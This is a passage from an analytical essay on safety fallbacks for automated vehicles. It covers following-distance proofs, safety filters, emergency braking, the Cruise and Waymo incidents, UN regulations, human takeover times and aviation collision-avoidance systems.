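| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 15 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 65 m |

The last case can happen, for example if the front car hits a lorry stopped across the road. A rear car that had kept its 40 metres and did exactly what the formula assumes would then hit the wreck at about 51 km/h. It could avoid the crash by braking harder than $b_{min}$, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. The gap can also be too short on snow. If the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² while the front car manages 4 on better tyres, the rear car needs about 70 metres, but a program still using the dry-road values will calculate that 40 is enough.

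The proof also relies on the measured gap, so it offers no protection if the recognition software misses the car in front.

Choosing the parameters involves value judgements as well as measurement. At 20 m/s, with cars 5 metres long, a gap of 40 metres allows about 1,600 cars an hour in each lane, and a gap of 22 metres allows about 2,700. The shorter gap relies on harder braking, which shifts some of the risk to the driver behind. Engineers cannot avoid the choice by using worst-case values for every parameter, because that would require a very long gap, and other drivers would keep cutting into it.

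*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point about RSS as a whole. The model permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. It aims only for a car that never causes a crash, since human drivers who break the rules may still crash into it. This resembles Chris Gerdes's proposal to base a car's decisions on its duties to others. The aim is defensible, but a company could meet it with a car that brakes abruptly and gets hit from behind unusually often without ever being at fault.

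### Tests with and without a filter

Several experiments have put a filter around a learned controller. Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks to control groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally output unsafe commands, but the filtered system provably prevented collisions. Phan and colleagues tested their version on a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas. They report that it kept the system safe without unduly reducing performance.

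The lack of collisions mainly confirms that the program implements the theorem correctly and runs fast enough. In a simulation, the researchers can make the filter's assumptions true, and the theorem then guarantees that there will be no collisions. The tests are more informative about how much the filter hinders driving, which matters because a car that never moved would also avoid every obstacle.

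In a test closer to ordinary driving, Matt Vitelli and colleagues at the driverless-car developer Woven Planet trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a rule-based layer that checked each path for collisions and physical feasibility (*SafetyNet*, 2021). The layer removed 95 per cent of the collisions that the learned planner had on its own. The researchers then drove the combined system in central San Francisco.

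This is strong evidence that simple checks catch most of a learned planner's obvious mistakes. The remaining 5 per cent show that passing such a check does not prove a path is safe. The check relies on a prediction of where other people will be, and if that prediction is wrong, it can approve a path that ends in a collision.

A filter can also affect what a policy learns. If a car trains with the filter switched on, it never experiences the crashes its actions would have caused, and it may learn to drive close to the limit and rely on the filter to intervene. The simplest remedy is to penalise every intervention during training. Developers should also report how often the filter intervenes on the road, not just how often the car crashes. A rising number of interventions would be an early sign that the policy has met conditions it cannot handle.

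### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the most widespread fallback on the road. In its basic form, it divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes when this falls below a threshold. It is usually a fallback for a human driver, but it can work the same way for a driving program.

Braking at $b$ can prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle only if it starts at least $v/2b$ seconds before the predicted impact. At 7 m/s², that is 1.0 second at 50 km/h and 2.0 seconds at 100 km/h. In two seconds, someone walking at a normal pace covers almost 3 metres, enough to step into the car's path or leave it. At higher speeds, the system must therefore either brake for people who may turn out to be in no danger or sometimes only reduce the force of an impact. Uber's one-second delay was a response to this problem, and at 50 km/h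 it used up all the time available.

An emergency brake is most useful when it has its own sensors and recognition software. Suppose the main system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the emergency brake misses one in 100. If the errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 cases. But they are unlikely to be fully independent, because darkness, road spray and unusual clothing make detection harder for many kinds of software. If the brake misses half the pedestrians the main system misses, both fail once in 2,000 cases. A second system that uses the same cameras and training data may help even less.

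Braking is the right response only if standing still is safe. It nearly always is when the car is 10 metres from a pedestrian, but the choice is harder when a car loses a sensor on a motorway, where stopping may be dangerous.

### When stopping is dangerous

The right minimal risk condition depends heavily on the operational design domain, as the British standards body BSI notes in *Minimal risk condition* (2023). On a quiet street, stopping in the lane may be adequate.

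Stopping in a live motorway lane can be deadly. Suppose a car stops over the crest of a hill, where approaching drivers first see it from 100 metres away. A driver travelling at 120 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 129 metres to stop, and so hits the car at about 73 km/h. Tunnels, railway crossings and fire station exits are also bad places to stop.

The alternative is to keep driving to somewhere safer, but that requires working sensors, working software and a correct estimate of the car's surroundings. A fallback that steers across two lanes to the hard shoulder may rely on the components whose failure triggered it. Engineers can reduce this problem by adding a separate set of sensors and a second computer. They can also have the car compute a route to a safe stop in every cycle while everything still works, as Mehmood and colleagues do with their stored plans.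 A stored route is safe only if traffic behaves as predicted, and it gets less reliable with every second.

The choice between stopping and moving depends on what has gone wrong. If the car misjudges that, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk can increase it.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over at the side of the road, with the woman trapped underneath. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7 miles per hour (11 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

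*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) draws on the investigation Cruise commissioned from outside lawyers and on an accompanying technical analysis. It attributes the dragging to a manoeuvre "designed to enhance safety". The taxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition and had not detected the person beneath it. In a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

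*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) traces the error back further. The software could not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit. It lost track of her after the first impact, and when it began to pull over, it no longer accounted for having just run over a presumed pedestrian. Her legs were partly visible to one camera, but the software did not detect her. Like Uber's software, it discarded information about a person that it needed seconds later.

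Nothing suggests that the car deviated from its rules, so the case is a good test of what rules can guarantee. Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible because it clears the lane and protects the passengers from following traffic, and the law expects human drivers to do it. The rule failed because its condition depended on a classification that was wrong. As a result, the car pulled over with a person underneath it, which nobody would have written a rule to do. Uber's system similarly classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, though nobody at Uber would have written a rule to that effect.

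*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* points out that Cruise could have avoided the dragging entirely with a more cautious rule, one that made the car wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the remote assistance contractors seem to have known of the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team worked it out early the next morning. The contractors might not have understood where the pedestrian was before the car moved, but knowing that she had been hit and that they could not see her would have been reason enough to keep the car still.

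A rule that a car must wait for confirmation before moving has to apply after every impact that might involve a person, because software can misjudge what happened, as Cruise's did. If a fleet had 1,000 minor collisions and each car waited five minutes, the cars would block lanes for a total of about 83 hours. That delay seems acceptable if it prevents one case like Cruise's, provided that the cars are not blocking an ambulance or standing on a railway line.

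California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had not initially told officials about the dragging. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

### Predictable rules and unforeseen cases

The recall also shows the strongest advantage of written rules, which is that people can read and correct them directly. Investigators could identify the step that went wrong, the company could state the correct response in a sentence, and engineers could change it across the whole fleet. If a learned policy had acquired the habit of pulling over after an impact, engineers would have had to find the habit by testing, train it away and check that the new training had not caused problems elsewhere, as in Liu's seesaw problem.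 A regulator can also read a rule and object to it before a crash.

But a reviewer who read the pull-over rule might still have missed the danger. They would have had to imagine a person hidden beneath the car and a collision detector that reported a side impact. Rules move part of the problem of novel situations from the network to the people who write the rules. People can anticipate some of these situations better because they have general knowledge, but they will miss others.

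Adding more rules helps only up to a point. The rule "stay still after any collision" would have prevented the dragging, but it needs exceptions for when the car is on a railway crossing, when it is on fire, and when rescuers have to move it to free somebody. The software must correctly detect when each exception applies, and a mistake could move the car when it should stay still. A fallback with few conditions is cruder but leaves less room for such errors. For a car that doesn't know what it has hit, staying still seems clearly the better default, with a person deciding on the exceptions.

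For rare events that engineers can describe, such as a sudden stop in front of the car, a rule with a proof is probably the best protection, because it works the first time without training examples. In a novel situation, its value depends on whether the proof's assumptions still hold. A burning lorry that blocks the lane is still an obstacle at a measurable distance, so the following-distance rule will stop the car even if its learned system was never trained on fires. But driving past a burning vehicle beside a clear lane violates no distance rule, so the fallback will allow it.

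### What the UN regulation requires

The UN vote that UN News reported in June 2026 covered two parallel texts. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries incorporate into their own law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country may adopt all or part of it, and must give written notice if it decides it cannot do so. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

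Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notification, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will then be considered adopted and take effect the same day. The secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP that he expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to a report published by CTV News.

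The texts distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over, known as a fallback user, from systems that do not. If the fallback user is unavailable or fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition (the UN's term for a minimal risk condition), according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle software company AUTOCRYPT.

The rules state when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how to reach it or where to end up, according to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Under the proposed guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in the lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International proposes to clarify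 that systems must aim for a safe location when they leave their operational design domain, whether or not a fallback user is present.

This flexibility is reasonable because no single manoeuvre suits both a city street and a motorway tunnel, but it means that most of the safety depends on the manufacturer's own analysis. Japan's representative, whose remarks appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, explained that the regulations rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Under one of the amendments proposed in June 2026, manufacturers would describe how a system responds to failures, whether by using a fallback, relying on duplicated components or switching functions off.

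The draft set a firmer rule for behaviour after a collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, quoted it in February as requiring a car to remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent". That rule would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because the Cruise taxi had detected a collision and misjudged only its type. The Alliance objected that the rule seems to rely on such agents always being nearby, which they are not in much of the country. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs suggests letting an appropriate person take over the controls when the car has to be moved before its systems can be checked. Leaving the exception to a person seems right, though it may not help if the car is empty and has stopped on a railway crossing.

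The Alliance also criticised the requirement that a system's driving "shall not cause collisions". It argued that hidden obstacles, unpredictable road users and the physics of braking make an absolute standard impossible for any driving system to meet, and it preferred a standard of no unreasonable risk. The industry has an obvious interest in a weaker duty, but the objection is sound as far as it goes. Even the proof behind RSS guarantees only that a car will not hit the one in front if certain assumptions hold. A regulator could ask manufacturers to publish these assumptions, including braking rates and response times, and to report how often real traffic violates them.

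The reporting rules may miss some of the most useful cases. In an April 2026 proposal, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International notes that manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that was necessary, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. A car that stopped just beyond the crest of a hill would therefore not count as a failure. On SAE International's reading, a completed pull-over like Cruise's would not have to be reported as a failure either, although the collision itself might be reportable under another heading.

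## Can a human take over in time?

Someone has to decide when a stopped car may move again, and many designs involve a person well before the car has to stop. In a Level 3 car, that person is in the driver's seat, perhaps reading, and must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. A robotaxi instead sends a question to someone in an office. Both arrangements use the general knowledge that people have and learned policies lack, but the person needs time to apply it.

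### How long drivers need

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In nearly all of them, people sat in a driving simulator, often with another task to do, while the simulated car drove itself. When a takeover request or a hazard appeared, the researchers measured how long the person took to brake, steer or press a button. The average across 520 sets of conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation of those averages was 1.45 seconds, which does not include differences between people in the same experiment.

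Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones, where they may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first. Part of the 2.72 seconds is therefore time drivers choose to take, not a limit on how fast they can act. The table uses their statistical model for urgent situations only. The last column adds the 13.8 metres that a car needs to brake to a stop from 50 km/h.

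| Situation | Average takeover time | Distance to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3, looking at a fixed screen, audible request | 2.15 s | 44 m |
| The same, with other traffic to consider | 2.58 s | 50 m |
| The same as the first row, but a silent request | 2.66 s | 51 m |
| The same as the first row, but holding a device | 2.71 s | 51 m |
| The same as the first row, but Level 2 | 1.62 s | 36 m |

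In this model the effects multiply, so a Level 3 driver who is holding a phone in traffic needs about 3.25 seconds to take over. The car, travelling at 50 km/h, reaches the pedestrian 25 metres ahead in 1.8 seconds. If the takeover request came as the pedestrian stepped out, the average Level 2 driver would touch the brake when the car was 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. The average driver in every other row of the table would touch it after the impact.

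Some real requests come even later. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two cars at the limits of their steering systems. One requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The paper compares these times with the 2.72 seconds it calls the minimum for regaining control safely. But that figure is an average, so a car that allowed exactly 2.72 seconds would still leave many drivers too little time.

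The experiments may also overstate how well drivers take over. Participants took over about a second faster the second time than the first, and half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. In the Delft experiment described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each person took over nine times, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. A driver on a real motorway may have been reading for an hour and may never have received a request before. Average takeover times also leave out people who did not react at all. However, people may react more slowly in a simulator than they would in real danger, because nobody can get hurt.

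Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average one. In a 2016 experiment, young drivers who were talking on the phone needed an average of 3.66 seconds to take over in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 60 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 1,500 more than 10. These estimates don't include drivers who have fallen asleep.

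### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two common definitions. Some researchers consider the takeover complete when the driver's hands are back on the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually more than 2 degrees of steering or 10 per cent of the brake pedal's travel. The time people need to get their hands ready hardly changes between situations, probably because the movement is largely a reflex, so this time reveals little about whether the driver understands what is happening.

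Deliberate steering can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues mention studies in which hurried drivers responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of their surroundings looked up and pressed the button sooner. But awareness added little to the prediction of when conscious control began once the researchers accounted for another measure of the driver's state. So a fast first reaction is a poor sign that the driver is ready.

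Recordings from real roads avoid some of the problems of simulators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. These drivers are supposed to watch the road, and most need no request to take over. Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 of the takeovers closely. In 65.6 per cent of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off.

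In 2,031 of the cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch, on average. Some of this would happen without any automation, because the gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have removed the difference in speed. But even a driver who has noticed the problem and chosen when to take over needs another second or so before the danger starts to recede, so a car should not switch off its emergency braking at the handover.

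Most experiments in the review suggest that a system should allow the driver between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds in these experiments, plus 6 seconds for the driver to steady the car and choose a manoeuvre. The total of 8.65 seconds is not an established optimum, because longer periods than those tested might have done better. In six of the nine listed experiments that compared several periods, the recommended period was the longest one tried.

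If the period is too long, drivers may take the early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend adapting the period to the driver and the traffic, which requires the car to predict how quickly the driver will respond. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this from eye movements in the five seconds before a takeover. They could use only 108 of their 168 trials, which is a problem for real cars because they also have to carry people they fail to measure.

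### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request (a "transition demand"), the car must begin a manoeuvre that brings it to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning, except after a severe failure.

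The ten seconds are the minimum time for which the car waits for the driver, and it must keep driving safely throughout. They don't guarantee that any danger will be at least ten seconds away. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal upper limit for this manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop. A system that relied on the whole sequence would have to recognise its limit more than half a kilometre ahead. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres.

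The regulation requires the car to handle emergencies itself. If a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent it, the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve when appropriate. It may also delay switching itself off until the danger has passed. This is the right division of work, given how long drivers need to take over. For example, the regulation lists a load falling from a lorry as an event that requires a takeover request. If the load lands 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h, the car reaches it in 1.7 seconds, so the car has to deal with the load itself, even though it can send the request.

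The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver has shown at least two signs of being available, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it finds fewer, it warns the driver and must issue a takeover request within 15 more seconds. Someone who lost consciousness could therefore go 45 seconds without a takeover request and 55 seconds before the car started to stop, which is acceptable only because the car needs no help in the meantime.

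When the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the system checks that they are attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or a mirror, before it switches off. This is better than treating a hand on the wheel as enough, but a driver can look straight at a lorry without yet knowing that it is about to pull out.

Few people own a car that works this way. Honda leased about 100 in Japan from 2021. Mercedes began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later in two US states, and BMW followed in Germany in 2024. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for limited areas. A month later, the German press reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because of high costs and weak demand. In early 2026, Level 3 was a rare option on expensive cars, while Level 2 systems were common. Most evidence about Level 3 takeovers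 therefore still comes from simulators.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they know how to, often because they consider the human operator unreliable. But they leave that same operator the hardest tasks, which they could not work out how to automate.

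The operator also loses the practice needed for those moments. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the ability to recall what to do. An operator needs a current picture of the plant too, which people build up by controlling it. Bainbridge noted that operators would arrive before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has not been following events when an alarm sounds must make decisions before they have that picture. Operators cannot watch all the time either, because even motivated people cannot pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

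Level 3 removes the duty to watch the road, the task people do worst. But it makes drivers' lack of awareness a bigger problem, because a driver who has been reading may not know which lane the car is in. At Level 2, the driver should know what is happening on the road, but has to do the tedious watching. Uber's operator in Tempe was responsible for watching the road when she looked down towards her phone.

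Better automation gives drivers less practice at taking over. Suppose a car issues one unplanned takeover request per 100 hours on motorways, and its owner drives 100 such hours a year. The owner then has one takeover a year to learn from. If engineers make these requests ten times rarer, the owner will have one every ten years. Far fewer takeovers can then go wrong, but in each one the driver is more likely to have forgotten what to do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

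Her argument applies to cars, except that drivers keep more of their practice. Plant operators could lose nearly all of theirs, while most owners of Level 3 cars still drive themselves through towns and on country roads. These owners keep the ordinary skills of steering and braking, but they don't practise taking control of a moving car in a situation the software could not handle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that preparing and training drivers would help more than inventing new kinds of warning, which seems right given how much faster people were the second time.

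Bainbridge wrote that if a failure develops too fast for even a trained operator to respond, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant.

### Asking someone in an office

A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so it contacts a remote assistant. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), operators worldwide use remote access to differing degrees, and some use it to control vehicles. In certain situations, a Waymo car sends a question to a "fleet response" agent, who answers it. Usually, a remote assistant gives advice or confirms a plan, and the car still steers and brakes.

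The network adds a delay both when it sends the pictures to the office and when it returns the answer. Suppose these delays total 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 4 metres in that time. If the assistant then needs five seconds to understand the scene, a reasonable time for someone who was just looking at another street, the car travels another 69 metres. Even with no network delay, remote assistance would be too slow for the pedestrian 25 metres ahead.

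If the car is standing still, the same five-second delay matters very little. The assistant can look at several cameras, think again or ask a colleague. Losing the connection is also much less dangerous, because the car can stay where it is. A moving car steered from an office would have no driver. Remote assistance therefore works best for a car that has stopped somewhere safe or is moving very slowly. A rule requiring Cruise's taxi to wait for confirmation after hitting a pedestrian would have used remote assistance this way.

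Staffing is a harder problem. A company can share a few assistants among many cars because the cars seldom need help at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars share 15 assistants, each car asks for help once an hour on an ordinary day, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. About eight assistants are busy on average, and cars rarely wait.

Now suppose that a power cut darkens the traffic lights, and each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. The 15 assistants can answer 1,800 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer about every 33 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and waits at a junction for the other 28. To keep up, the company would need about 91 assistants, six times its current number. These numbers are invented, but they show why a system that works well for months can fail within an hour.

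### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding.

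This worked for the first few hours. Around 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

During those 11 hours, the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at most about 60, someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. These are fair objections to using the total as a measure of obstruction. However, the regulator also asked how long the stops lasted, and Waymo's answer gives only the two-minute minimum,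 so a three-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one.

The delays affected emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered them. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars by hand. At a city hearing, it acknowledged that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for these crews.

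In a blog post quoted by Stanford CIS, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. For a single car, a dark traffic light is a rare event with a known rule, but the company had not prepared for hundreds of cars sending questions about dark lights at the same time. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, although the software was designed to make a car wait indefinitely for an answer. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if assistants treat each car as a separate case.

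Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company announced a software update to let cars cross junctions with dark signals "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures and new training for first responders.

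These changes should help in the next blackout, mostly because the cars will ask people for help less often. That is reasonable for dark signals because engineers can describe the situation and the law specifies what to do. A flood or an earthquake might produce a surge of different questions, and the new alert and the blackout setting may be of little use then. A more general safeguard would be to limit the number of cars on the road to what the assistants could handle if many cars asked for help at once. That would cost money every day to prevent a rare failure, so a company may not do it unless a regulator insists. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automation, told Insurance Journal that the outage shows the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

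### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human operator of an automated system that fails absorbs the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The prosecution after the Tempe crash partly fits this description. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, another prosecutor charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, the only criminal penalty anyone faced over the crash. She bore some blame, because her job was to watch the road and an attentive person might well have seen Elaine Herzberg in time. But Uber had disabled or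 delayed the car's automatic braking and given one person a task that, as Bainbridge had explained decades earlier, people do badly.

If a car issues a takeover request half a second before it leaves its lane, its manufacturer could argue that the driver had received a warning and was in control when the car crashed. The law should therefore account for what the driver could have done in the time available, as well as who had control at the moment of impact.

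The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 links criminal responsibility to a transition period. For each authorised vehicle, a company (usually the manufacturer or software developer) answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

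After the car issues a takeover request, this protection lasts until the person takes control or the transition period ends, whichever is sooner. The person then has a driver's responsibilities, even if they have not touched the wheel. The Act does not set the period's length in seconds, but the period must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The car must drive safely until the period ends and deal safely with someone who doesn't respond. In 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

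Under these rules, a company cannot avoid responsibility for a two-second emergency by sounding an alarm just before the impact. But drivers lose their legal protection as soon as they take the wheel, even though they could have kept it by waiting until the period ended. A conscientious driver might take over after three seconds and may not yet understand the scene. A court could take this into account, but it would be better for the car to keep its emergency braking active and help the driver through the next few seconds. UN Regulation 157 already forbids switching off such safety systems when the automated driving ends.

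### Handover when there is time

These objections don't apply when the car can foresee the need for a handover. Motorway exits are on the map, and a car can often learn about snow or roadworks several minutes before reaching them. For planned events, UN Regulation 157 requires the car to request a handover early enough that it can stop before the event if nobody responds. The driver can then put down a book, look around and decide whether to go on. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes an experiment that gave even more time to people who had been allowed to sleep. The simulated car raised the backrest and gave them 30 seconds before it came to a standstill.

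People are especially valuable when a situation is new and the car has time to wait for their help. A driver who sees a fire beside the motorway may know that the smoke is toxic or notice a police officer waving cars back. But the car has to avoid asking for help needlessly. The novelty detector in the earlier example raised 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each one triggered a handover, the driver would be interrupted for nothing about every 17 minutes and would soon stop taking the requests seriously.

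The car can also gain some time by slowing down. If it detects something strange 300 metres ahead while travelling at a constant 130 km/h, it arrives in 8.3 seconds, less than the regulation's ten. If it immediately starts braking at a gentle 2 m/s², it takes 13 seconds and arrives at 37 km/h. The regulation allows the car to slow down while it waits for the driver. If the alarm proves false in the meantime, the driver doesn't have to do anything.

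## How do aircraft, air defence and financial markets handle split-second decisions?

Unlike a car, an aircraft can't always slow down to gain time to interpret a strange scene, because it falls if it flies too slowly. Engineers in aviation, air defence and electronic trading began automating fast decisions decades before carmakers did. Most of their systems use written rules or tables computed in advance. They therefore provide good evidence about fallbacks, but poor evidence about how learned policies behave in new situations.

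### Taking over at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. To prevent them, the US Air Force uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which checks the ground around the aircraft's projected path using GPS and a stored terrain map. The system starts an automatic recovery "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

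Suppose a fighter is diving at an angle $\theta$ of 30 degrees and a speed $v$ of 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. It takes a time $t$ of one second to roll upright, then curves upwards with a constant acceleration $a$ of 40 m/s². The height it needs is

$$h = v\,t\sin\theta + \frac{v^2}{a}(1-\cos\theta)$$

The first term is 125 metres and the second is 209, so the recovery must begin at least 334 metres above level ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the measured position. If the pilot takes two seconds to respond, a system that only warned the pilot would have to do so at 584 metres, a height at which a pilot practising an attack may be diving on purpose.

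An automatic system can wait to intervene until there is almost no harmless explanation for what is happening. Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighter units, lists among the design requirements that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Waiting keeps false alarms rare, and the system doesn't need to detect whether the situation is new or determine why the pilot has not reacted. Like a Simplex switch, it intervenes just before recovery becomes impossible.

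Air Force and NASA testers flew 141 hours with the system and let it perform about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. According to a later article in the magazine, the Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months. The magazine describes another case, in which a pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the aircraft upright.

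The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots, probably because the two counts come from different dates. These counts are more believable than most claims about prevented accidents, because the system acts so late that a pilot who had not begun to pull up would almost certainly have crashed without it. The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such deaths, but this is a developer's figure and much harder to check.

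A terrain map doesn't show other aircraft, so the developers built a second system for mid-air collisions and have since combined the two. The recovery leaves the aircraft climbing or flying level, which is not a stable state, so somebody still has to fly it.

### A decision table computed in advance

ACAS X is a family of systems, developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its predecessor follows hand-written rules about when to alert. For ACAS X, engineers instead wrote down a model of how aircraft move, with a probability for each movement, and assigned costs to collisions and to unnecessary alerts. A computer then worked backwards from possible collisions to find the cheapest advice in every situation:

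$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s$ is the present state (mainly positions and speeds), $a$ is a piece of advice and $c(s,a)$ is its immediate cost. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The sum adds the expected cost of everything that follows, assuming the best advice from then on.

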